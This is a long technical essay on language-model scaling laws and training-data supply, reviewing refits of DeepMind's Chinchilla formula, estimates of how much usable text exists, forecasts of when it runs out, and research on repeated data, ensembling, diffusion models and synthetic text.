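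The five outliers are the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Some of their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of models with similar compute, and Epoch AI could not explain why. A model with unlimited parameters trained on 300 billion tokens would have an even lower ratio. If the high losses did not come from a fault in training, very large models trained on little text do worse than the formula predicts, and nostalgebraist could have been right about Gopher's data for reasons the formula doesn't include.

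### What remains of the case for more data

Gopher was short of text under all five sets of constants. Doubling its tokens would have helped two to four times as much as doubling its parameters. The result for Chinchilla, which nostalgebraist had also counted as limited by data, depends on the constants. With Epoch AI's constants, its size and data penalties are nearly balanced, at 0.081 and 0.075. With those in the last two rows of the table, it is short of parameters.

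The expected gains from more text also shrink. Gopher's data penalty falls from 0.251 to 0.132, so unlimited text would have helped it about half as much as nostalgebraist calculated. For PaLM's compute, the best split becomes roughly 150 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens, compared with 6.7 trillion tokens in nostalgebraist's version. The new split is close to what DeepMind had suggested by another method. The expected improvement over the real PaLM drops from 0.042 to 0.012.

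The new constants also change estimates of wasted money. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, put the cost of training PaLM at about $12 million and said that $9 million of it was wasted on a bad split of compute between model size and training data. With the new constants, the estimated waste is about $5 million.

The refit describes small runs more accurately than the original formula does, but it does worse on the only large comparison DeepMind made. It predicts that Chinchilla's loss should be 1.3 per cent below Gopher's. The original formula predicts 2.9 per cent, and DeepMind measured 3.5 per cent. Chinchilla's improved training algorithm may account for some of the difference, but the refit deserves some caution at that scale too.

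Epoch AI found that, for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, its own fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, the low end implies a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the high end implies one with 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion. A forecast of when text would run out is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three in the number of tokens needed, in addition to any uncertainty about how much text exists.

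### The shape of the formula

Better constants don't help if the formula has the wrong mathematical form. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a rival formula called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model, and reports that it fits and extrapolates better than DeepMind's formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the two on 117 models trained on computer code and reports an average error of 0.82 per cent for Farseer and 1.03 per cent for DeepMind's formula.

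The two formulas therefore fit those runs almost equally well but give different limits. The loss on code can never fall below 0.22 in DeepMind's formula, while it can fall to zero in Farseer's. Zero is hard to believe, since nobody can fully predict what a programmer will name a variable, but the data did not rule it out. Nardo had preferred DeepMind's formula to Kaplan's partly because English has some irreducible unpredictability and only DeepMind's formula allowed for it. That is a good reason to include a constant, but it doesn't make the constant's fitted value reliable. The values in the table above range from 1.69 to 1.91 for the same experiments.

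Researchers can test extrapolation only up to the largest training run they have the resources for. Videau and colleagues held back three runs of about 10^22 FLOP, with models of up to 10.8 billion parameters, to test their furthest extrapolation. Chinchilla used about 60 times that much compute.

### Whether parameters and tokens should grow together

The rule of equal growth has much better support, because other groups have tested it on new models. Porian and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs, to correct Kaplan's method step by step. They started from an exponent near 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured before they adjusted for batch size and published 0.73. The table gives Porian and colleagues' results on a large collection of web pages.

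| Correction | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute in the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune training settings for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The two largest corrections both concern small models. Leaving out the last layer understates compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was often longer than the best total length of training for a small model. Small models therefore had to train on extra text to get past the warm-up, so small compute budgets seemed to need more tokens than they did.

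The final row is an impressive forecast. Porian and colleagues extrapolated more than 20,000-fold, from compute budgets of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP to Chinchilla's, and predicted a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. They tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, but they checked and thought the effect was small.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan left out embedding parameters, which make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters but hardly matter in a very large one. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, left out the embeddings, and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. The exponent came out at 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five models of at most 4.6 million parameters and got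 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The simulation shows how Kaplan could have got his answer, but it doesn't independently test DeepMind's formula because it assumes the formula is correct.

DeepMind's parameter counts were also in doubt. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla paper from their dimensions. With a standard formula, every result differed from the published size, by up to 15.2 per cent. They then refitted the scaling law with the published sizes and with two alternative sets. In each case the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by only about 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

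They then changed the model sizes to see what would break the result. If every size is wrong by the same percentage, the best ratio changes but still stays constant as compute grows. If every size is wrong by the same number of parameters, small models are distorted most, and the best ratio rises or falls with compute. Kaplan's omission of the embeddings was roughly an error of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers could keep relying on DeepMind's rule. But they used the runs that Epoch AI had recovered, and so did several of the other studies that support the rule. Their agreement shows that DeepMind's experiments were analysed soundly in the end, but it is only weak evidence about whether other data or other kinds of model would behave the same way.

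### Other data and other architectures

Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer, commented on Nardo's essay that the main lesson of the episode was to doubt "the generality and utility" of scaling laws. Cannell argued that human brains learn language from orders of magnitude less data than language models do, so the existing recipe for these models was far too inefficient to lead to general intelligence. Cannell also pointed to mounting evidence that models trained on the internet memorise the tests used to judge them, a problem that gets worse with more data.

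Neither argument shows that the laws are wrong for the models they describe. The brain is evidence that some other learner can follow a different law, and memorised tests distort benchmark scores more than they distort the loss on fresh text. A stronger argument for Cannell's conclusion is that the best split might depend on the data and the architecture, in which case a rule measured on one combination would be a poor guide to another.

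Czech and colleagues collected published exponents from many fields. For standard language models trained on text, the recent exponents for model size run from about 0.45 to 0.58. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found values across nearly that whole range, with 0.450 on an early version of its dataset, 0.524 on a later one and 0.578 on a third collection of text. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.45 means a model 8 times larger, and 0.58 means one 14 times larger. Kaplan's rule gives one 29 times larger. For text, the replications support growing model size and training data roughly equally, and they exclude Kaplan's rule.

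The exponent varies more for other kinds of data. It was 0.37 for images in one multimodal model and 0.78 for one type of protein model. For code, DeepMind measured 0.53, but the constants in *Scaling Laws for Code* imply 0.38. They also imply that the best model for 10^21 FLOP has 1.1 billion parameters and is trained on 150 billion tokens, or over 130 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's estimate for text with the same compute was 2.9 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter. Equal growth keeps the best ratio constant as compute increases but doesn't fix it at 20, a number that is much less general than the equal-growth rule.

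Some of the variation comes from how the studies measured the optimum. Most used DeepMind's second method and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. Czech and colleagues showed that this gives a slightly wrong answer even on perfect data generated from DeepMind's own formula, because the true curve is lopsided. The error is larger when the tested model sizes are not centred on the best one. On Meta's published runs for Llama 3, the parabolas overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent compared with a direct fit, but Czech and colleagues put the cost of that error at 6.5 per cent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

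### Why the earlier error lasted two years

Nardo, who wrote the essay as a six-hour paid trial for Epoch AI, noticed that a mistaken scaling law can go undetected because "the law dissuades the very actions which would falsify it". Developers who followed the Kaplan rule did not train on much more than 300 billion tokens, so they never saw how much training on more text would have helped and had no evidence from their own results that the rule was wrong.

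Nardo's own data suggest that developers did not follow the Kaplan rule very closely. Across 45 language models published between 2018 and August 2022, parameters grew about threefold a year and training tokens about 2.3-fold. If developers had followed the rule strictly, parameters would have grown about fourfold a year and tokens about 1.7-fold. But the largest models, which would have provided the most informative test, fit the argument well, since Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were all trained on no more than the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3.

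Errors in the Chinchilla rule could in principle go unnoticed in the same way. But developers often train on far more text than the rule recommends, as Meta did with Llama 3, because a small model is cheaper to run, so high ratios of tokens to parameters get tested routinely. Few companies have reason to go back to ratios near one token per parameter, where the five unexplained runs lie.

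## How much text there was to train on

Forecasters disagreed about whether the world had the 20 trillion tokens needed to train a trillion-parameter model under the Chinchilla rule. Their 2022 estimates ranged from about 3 trillion tokens to tens of thousands of trillions, mostly because they counted different things.

### What counts as available text

In the widest sense, the supply of text is everything people have written, including private messages and unscanned books. Only part of it is public, and developers discard most of that part because it is duplicated, garbled or badly written. The amount they have already put into training sets is smaller still. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the larger amounts in this table for Epoch AI. Brackets show 95 per cent intervals.

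| What is counted | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The whole web, including closed platforms and messaging apps | 3,100 trillion (1,900 to 5,200 trillion) |
| The indexed web, which search engines can reach | 510 trillion (130 to 2,100 trillion) |
| Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages | 130 trillion (100 to 260 trillion) |
| Usable text on the indexed web, at 10 to 40 per cent of the central estimate | 50 to 200 trillion |
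| Training sets described in papers by mid-2022, pooled by nostalgebraist | 3.2 trillion |
| Chinchilla's training run | 1.4 trillion |

The first and fifth rows differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Someone who said in 2022 that text was nearly exhausted and someone who said there was plenty could both have been right about the quantity they had in mind.

### Adding up the known training sets

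nostalgebraist started from what developers had already gathered, and complained that their papers were too vague to show whether text was running out. The papers gave the amount of web text that survived filtering but not the size of the original scrape. A reader couldn't tell whether DeepMind had collected most of the good text on the web or a small sample of it.

So nostalgebraist added up the datasets that the papers described and tried to overestimate the total rather than underestimate it. Most of the total came from DeepMind's MassiveText. The figures for Chinchilla's training imply this split of MassiveText's roughly 2.3 trillion tokens.

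| Part of MassiveText | Tokens | Passes in Chinchilla's training |
|---|---|---|
| News | 670 billion | 0.21 |
| Books | 560 billion | 0.75 |
| MassiveWeb, DeepMind's own web scrape | 510 billion | 1.24 |
| Code from GitHub | 430 billion | 0.13 |
| C4, another filtered web scrape | 180 billion | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 3.40 |

To get from there to 3.2 trillion, nostalgebraist added text from other developers' collections and counted Google's web scrape in full, as if none of it overlapped with DeepMind's.

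Specialised text looked scarcer still. Several groups had already copied much of the public code on GitHub, and nostalgebraist guessed there might be a trillion tokens of code in the world, but not vastly more. Practically all of arXiv, the main archive of physics and mathematics papers, came to 21 billion tokens, enough by the Chinchilla rule for a model with 1 billion parameters. Books were the most puzzling, because neither DeepMind nor Google had disclosed whether its collection held nearly every digitised book or only a sample.

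The total of 3.2 trillion tokens left out text that filters had rejected, pages that the original scrapes had missed, books that no developer had obtained, and private writing. The missing web text mattered by far the most. DeepMind's two web collections held about 690 billion tokens, roughly half of 1 per cent of Epoch AI's later figure for Common Crawl. Even if only a tenth of Common Crawl was good enough to use, that would be 13 trillion tokens, four times nostalgebraist's total for all kinds of text.

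A remark in Google's paper on PaLM supported the lower figure less than it seemed to. The researchers stopped training at 780 billion tokens and noted that some of their sources began to repeat after that point. This was evidence that one particular mix of sources was running short. Developers choose how much of the mix each source makes up, and a small source with a large share runs out early. DeepMind repeated Wikipedia in training Chinchilla while using only about a fifth of its news and an eighth of its code. Google could have continued by drawing more heavily on its other sources, perhaps with some loss of quality.

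If 3.2 trillion tokens had been the true limit, developers would have reached it almost at once. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would train a model with 160 billion parameters, using about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, only 1.2 times PaLM's compute.

### From an amount of text to a date

In September 2022 Nardo took the 3.2 trillion tokens as a cap and worked out when language models would reach it. The first date extends the past growth of training sets in Nardo's dataset of language models. If T is the number of years since the start of 2018, the fitted line is

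log₁₀ D = 0.356 × T + 9.88.

The logarithm of 3.2 trillion is about 12.5, so the line reaches the cap when T is 7.37, in May 2025.

For the second date, Nardo assumed that training compute would keep growing as before, 6.8-fold a year, but that developers would now split it according to DeepMind's rule. Nardo used the exponents from DeepMind's third method, in which tokens grow as C^0.54. Raising 6.8 to the power 0.54 gives 2.8-fold growth in tokens a year, and the line becomes

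log₁₀ D = 0.450 × T + 9.81.

Under the Chinchilla rule, training data would reach the cap when T is 5.99, in December 2023, 17 months earlier than under the old trend. Once the text had run out, all further growth in compute would have to go into parameters. Nardo noticed that, from December 2023 until the spring of 2025, model size would therefore grow faster and data more slowly than under the old trend, even though the Chinchilla rule favours data.

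Both lines describe a typical model in the dataset, and the largest training runs were well ahead of them. On the second line, a model from April 2022 would have about 530 billion training tokens, but Chinchilla already had 1.4 trillion by then. A developer that started from Chinchilla and increased its text 2.8-fold a year would have reached the cap in January 2023. Nardo's date also depends on DeepMind's third method, the one with the faulty fit. With a fixed 20 tokens per parameter and the same growth in compute, the date moves from December 2023 to May 2024.

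These corrections shift the answer by months. The cap itself was a much weaker premise, and Nardo presented it as a supposition.

### High-quality text in 2022

Epoch AI estimated the stock directly in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). It published the first version in November 2022, with a forum post that gave nostalgebraist's essay as background. That version put all language data at between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words, a range too wide to constrain much. It put high-quality text at 4.6 to 17 trillion words, and this estimate produced an early date for running out.

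To get it, they estimated how much text there was in sources such as books, scientific papers and public code. Based on what developers had been training on, they then modelled high-quality text as a roughly even mix of these curated sources and scraped web pages, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. Because the mix was fixed, a limited supply of books and papers also limited how much of the web could count as high-quality, however many good pages there were.

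Villalobos and colleagues projected the demand for text in two ways. The first projection extended the past growth of training sets, and the second calculated how much text the Chinchilla rule would call for as compute grew. Epoch warned that extending the historical trend was likely to be misleading, but for high-quality text the two projections nearly agreed. The median date for running out was mid-2024 by the first and early 2024 by the second, with 90 per cent ranges that ended in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues summarised this as exhaustion before 2026, so the 2026 date attached to the study was the late end of its forecast.

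The projections were further apart for low-quality text. It would run out in 2032 (range 2028 to 2039) under the historical trend and in 2040 (range 2034 to 2048) under the compute projection. A reader could therefore have concluded from the same study either that text would run out in two years or that it would last nearly two decades, depending on how much the quality of web text mattered.

### Counting the web

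The 2024 version dropped the fixed mix and started from the web as a whole. As a stand-in for the indexed web, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

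Their median of 510 trillion is somewhat higher because they simulated the whole range of each quantity, and the range for the number of pages extends much further upwards than downwards.

They checked this against a separate estimate based on how much text people upload. They used user statistics from the main online platforms to calculate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then scaled that figure by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years, which gave the 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. Much of this text is on closed platforms or in private messages, and they doubted that developers could use it at scale. Even if developers could, adding it to the indexed web would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half.

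The researchers adjusted the raw total twice to estimate what they call the effective stock. Based on experiments with filtered web text, they believed that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated pages without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the result by up to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. Their final estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A quarter of the 510 trillion raw tokens is only about 130 trillion, so more than half of the effective stock comes from counting the same text more than once.

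Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. The second projection again used the Chinchilla rule, in the form

D = √(20 × C / 6).

At 5 × 10^28 FLOP, this gives about 410 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues combined the two projections and got a median date of 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

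The Chinchilla rule gives the latest plausible date, because developers often use more text than it recommends. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which moved the date to 2027. With a hundred times as many tokens per parameter, it uses ten times as much text, which moved the date to 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues gave two reasons for moving the date from 2024 to 2028, neither related to how fast developers were using text. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. The evidence on repeated training raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, a little short of the published 300 trillion.

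One can see how much the stock matters by putting different stocks into Nardo's two lines.

| Stock of text | Date under the Chinchilla rule | Date on the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 trillion tokens (nostalgebraist) | December 2023 | May 2025 |
| 10 trillion tokens (Epoch AI, 2022) | early 2025 | autumn 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens (Epoch AI, 2024) | spring 2028 | late 2030 |

With Epoch AI's later estimate of the text stock, Nardo's method gives the same year as Epoch AI's own median. The match is partly luck, because Nardo's projection of training set size was still below the largest actual sets in 2024 and was rising faster than Epoch AI's. But most of the gap between "next year" and "the end of the decade" came from different estimates of the stock. The table also shows that 94 times as much text adds less than four and a half years under the Chinchilla rule, because use grows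 exponentially.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web was growing by somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent a year. Google's index seemed to have stayed about the same size for a decade, which is surprising because people keep publishing new pages, though old ones also disappear. Even at 10 per cent, the supply of text would be growing far more slowly than demand.

In August 2024 Epoch AI widened the definition again to include images, video and audio, converted into an equivalent amount of text. It estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens available by 2030. The same analysis puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, whereas the June study put it at 510 trillion tokens, or about 400 trillion words. This discrepancy is small next to the fiftyfold range, but such differences make the estimates hard to compare.

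### What developers trained on

The published sizes of training sets provide a check on the claims above. The figures below are tokens processed in training, so they can count the same text more than once.

| Year | Model | Developer | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 1.4 trillion |
| 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google | about 4 trillion (an outside estimate) |
| 2024 | DBRX | Databricks | 12 trillion |
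| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Meta | 15 trillion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 15.6 trillion |
| 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 18 trillion |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 trillion |
| 2026 | Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 17 trillion |

The figures for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of what developers have disclosed about their training data. The Qwen3 figure comes from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), and the Trinity Large figure comes from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

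The cap of 3.2 trillion tokens failed first. Google probably passed it in 2023, before Nardo's December date, and by mid-2024 Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on nearly five times as much. Llama 3.1 is the clearest case because Meta reported using no synthetic data from other language models to pre-train it, so machine-written text cannot explain the difference. nostalgebraist had added up only the text that a few companies chose to keep in 2021 and 2022, when the Kaplan rule gave them little reason to want more than a few hundred billion tokens. They could probably have collected far more.

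Epoch AI's 2022 forecast correctly predicted how fast developers would use text but underestimated how much good text there was. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, with a median date of 2024 for running out, which implied that the largest training sets would reach about 10 trillion tokens that year. They did, and then somewhat exceeded it. At 0.8 words per token, Llama 3.1's training set is about 12 trillion words, which is above the middle of the forecast's range for high-quality text but still inside it. Villalobos and colleagues went wrong by tying the amount of good web text to the amount of books and papers.

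Nardo's growth rate has also held up. From Chinchilla to Qwen3, the training sets in the table grew 26-fold in a little over three years, or just under threefold a year. Nardo expected 2.8-fold a year under the Chinchilla rule. This comparison somewhat overstates Nardo's accuracy, because it uses two very large training sets and the projection was for typical models.

The 2024 forecast is harder to judge. Its scenario of exhaustion in 2025 did not happen. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about an eighth of the effective stock, and the largest models have not been trained on anywhere near a hundred times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter, less than twice the Chinchilla ratio. The central forecast implies training sets of roughly 58 trillion tokens in 2026, if they grow 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion in 2024. No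 model in the table comes near that, and Trinity Large was trained on less than half as many tokens as Qwen3. This slowdown could mean that good text is getting scarce, but Trinity Large's developer, Arcee, is much smaller than Qwen3's, Alibaba, and one Arcee model is weak evidence about the limit.

The companies with the most compute have mostly stopped publishing the size of their training sets, so outsiders have to infer it. Villalobos and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, using training compute estimates of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much compute corresponds to 13 trillion tokens. If the developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, the same compute corresponds to 29 trillion.

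## Whether a shortage of text would stop progress

In August 2022, when Ajeya Cotra posted an update to her forecasts, a reader asked whether language models would run out of text before they became transformative. Bio Anchors had put the median training requirement for a transformative model at 22 trillion data points, and nostalgebraist had counted only 3.2 trillion tokens of text. The worry is that improving models requires lowering their loss, which requires more new text, so progress will slow once developers have used up the world's finite supply.

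The supply of text is finite, though much larger than 3.2 trillion tokens. The other two premises are weaker. Developers can lower the loss without finding more text by training on the same text again, building larger models or generating text with models. They can also improve a model's abilities without lowering its loss on text.

### Training on the same text again

In 2022 most developers of large models trained on their text only once, and there was some evidence that repetition did harm. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90 per cent were unique and 10 per cent were copies of a small sample. When a model with 800 million parameters saw a sample of 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times, it did about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition. Repeating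 a sample only a few times, or a very large number of times, did little damage. The researchers suspected that at intermediate numbers of repeats the model could just about memorise the sample and used much of its capacity to do so. They extrapolated to models of GPT-3's size and predicted that seeing text just twice would do noticeable harm, though they expected less harm in longer training runs.

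Six months later, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific work. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) had only 106 billion tokens of papers, reference works and other scientific material, so they trained on it for about four and a quarter passes. The loss on held-out text kept falling through four passes for every model size. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, began to overfit at the start of the fifth pass, meaning it learned the training text so closely that its predictions on other text got worse. Its scores on 57 mostly non-scientific BIG-bench tasks showed no such decline. Taylor and colleagues thought that careful selection of the text, or something about scientific writing, might explain why repetition worked.

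They had no second model trained on 450 billion fresh tokens, however. Their result showed that repetition can help, but it couldn't show how much worse it is than new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, made that comparison with over 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained one large model on 178 billion fresh tokens and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens four times over. The second had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher, and in similar experiments benchmark scores showed no significant difference up to about four passes. (Loss changes slowly with data, so 0.5 per cent is less trivial than it sounds. By the constants in the same paper, training on about a sixth less fresh text would have done as much damage.)

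Muennighoff and colleagues then extended DeepMind's formula to cover repeated text. They replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number,

D′ = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R / 15.4)),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. They estimated the constant 15.4 from 182 of their runs, and it means that each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. The table gives the results for several numbers of passes.

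| Passes over the text | Equivalent fresh text, as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 36% |
| No limit | 16.4 | approaches 0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repeating data stops bringing worthwhile gains after around 16 passes. This is consistent with the earlier findings of harm, because Hernandez and colleagues had repeated a small part of their data many times, while Muennighoff and colleagues repeated all of it. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* uses the earlier design with models trained by more recent methods, and still finds large losses when a moderately sized subset is repeated many times. A developer short of text should therefore repeat the whole collection a few times rather than a favourite part of it hundreds of times.

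### When repetition does harm

In the 2023 formula, further passes over the same text eventually stop helping but never make the model worse. In some of the experiments, however, the loss rose again after too many passes. Muennighoff and colleagues removed these runs, where they could identify them, before fitting the formula. They expected that better training settings could prevent the rise.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm back in. They counted repeated tokens as fully useful but added a penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest form is

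P × R × N / U,

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. To test the formula, they trained the models that each version recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes. Theirs, in a fuller form, called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was lower by about 0.09.

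Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without relying on a fitted formula for loss. For every model size they also trained models once on different amounts of fresh text, so they could look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth between 87 and 102 per cent of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

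2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

passes, where D counts repeats. That is roughly five passes at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and ten at a ratio of 300. The 2023 formula doesn't reach half value until about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong's main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters and used one set of training settings, so the exact figures may not hold for much larger models, but they suggest that Muennighoff and colleagues were too optimistic about high numbers of passes.

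Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times the compute needs twice as much text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that compute for pre-training, the main stage of training on text, grows fourfold a year, while web text grows 3 per cent a year. At that rate the demand for text doubles every year, so four passes over the same text would postpone a shortage by two years, and sixteen passes by four years. The 2026 results suggest a delay closer to two years than four. These delays cannot be added to Epoch AI's median date of 2028 for running out of text, because Epoch AI had already counted repetition in its stock of 300 trillion tokens.

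### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get on a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They trained on only 200 million tokens. With the usual training settings, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With that change, each larger model they tried did better than the smaller ones.

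The second improvement was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimated the lowest loss each approach could reach: 3.75 with the usual settings, 3.43 with stronger weight decay, and 3.17 with ensembling as well. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but an ensemble of five models they trained already matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much text. Because running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, they also trained a single small model on a mixture of the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

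These methods also remove most of the reason to expect that extra compute will make models worse. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues to 100 million tokens. The predicted loss bottomed out at 3.35 with about 10^19 FLOP and then rose. When they adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to each model and added ensembles, the loss kept falling, to below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP. The earlier recipe had used settings suited to small models and short runs.

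A more radical option is to train diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Different words are hidden on each pass, so the models can learn more from repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they overtake standard models when text is scarce. Ni, Liu and colleagues estimate in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could go through a trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss began to rise. That number is an extrapolation, since such a run would take nearly twice the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. In a single pass, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as standard models for the same compute, which makes them a poor choice while text is plentiful.

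The main weakness of this research is its small scale. Kim and colleagues used between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens of web text, and the advantage stayed about the same across that range. Leading developers use more than ten trillion tokens, about four orders of magnitude more. If a fivefold saving in text also held for the largest models, it would offset a little over two years of growth in demand.

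### Larger models on the same text

Nardo had assumed that when text ran out, all further growth in compute would go into parameters. DeepMind's formula shows how much this would help. The version that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's runs on the C4 web scrape is convenient for the purpose because its two exponents are equal:

L = 1.87 + 521 / N^0.353 + 1488 / D^0.353.

At the best split of compute, the size penalty and the data penalty are then equal. Suppose a developer has only half the text that this split requires. The data penalty rises by a factor of 2^0.353, or 1.28. To reach the same loss, the developer must cut the size penalty to 72% of its former value, which takes 2.5 times as many parameters. Training 2.5 times the parameters on half the tokens takes 1.25 times the compute. The same steps give the rest of the table.

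| Share of the text available | Parameters needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 × | 1 × |
| One half | 2.5 × | 1.25 × |
| One third | 6.2 × | 2.1 × |
| One quarter | 17 × | 4.2 × |
| One fifth | 60 × | 12 × |
| One sixth | 430 × | 71 × |
| Less than about one seventh | impossible | impossible |

A larger model can make up for the loss of half the training text with little extra compute. If six-sevenths of the text is lost, no increase in model size is enough, because the penalty for limited data alone is then as large as the combined penalties for limited data and limited model size were before. Epoch AI's constants give the same limit.

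The formula can also be applied to Nardo's scenario. If a developer has split its compute optimally between parameters and text and then runs out of new text, using 100 times the compute to add parameters alone lowers the loss as much as 18 times the compute would with fresh text. Unlimited parameters would lower it as much as about 51 times the compute would with fresh text, which is just under three years of ordinary progress if compute grows fourfold a year.

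Even this is probably optimistic, because extra parameters help less when text is scarce, as Videau and colleagues found. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a limit for parameters as well as for repetition. Under their limit, a model of any size counts as at most 6.3 times the best size for its unique text. Making up for the loss of half the text then takes 2.1 times the compute, and no model is large enough to make up for losing much more than half. But they trained their models with the usual weak weight decay, and Kim and colleagues showed that larger models gain more when weight decay is stronger. The true exchange rate between compute and text may therefore lie between the rates with and without the parameter limit.

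### Text written by models

In a September 2022 comment on Nardo's essay, ESRogs expected developers to get around the limit "by generating (and curating) synthetic data". ESRogs thought a model could avoid learning its own mistakes if the developer evaluated the generated text before training on it. ESRogs compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became very strong at chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of a game determine who has won, so the program can learn from games that no human played. The difficulty with text in general is finding a comparable way to evaluate it.

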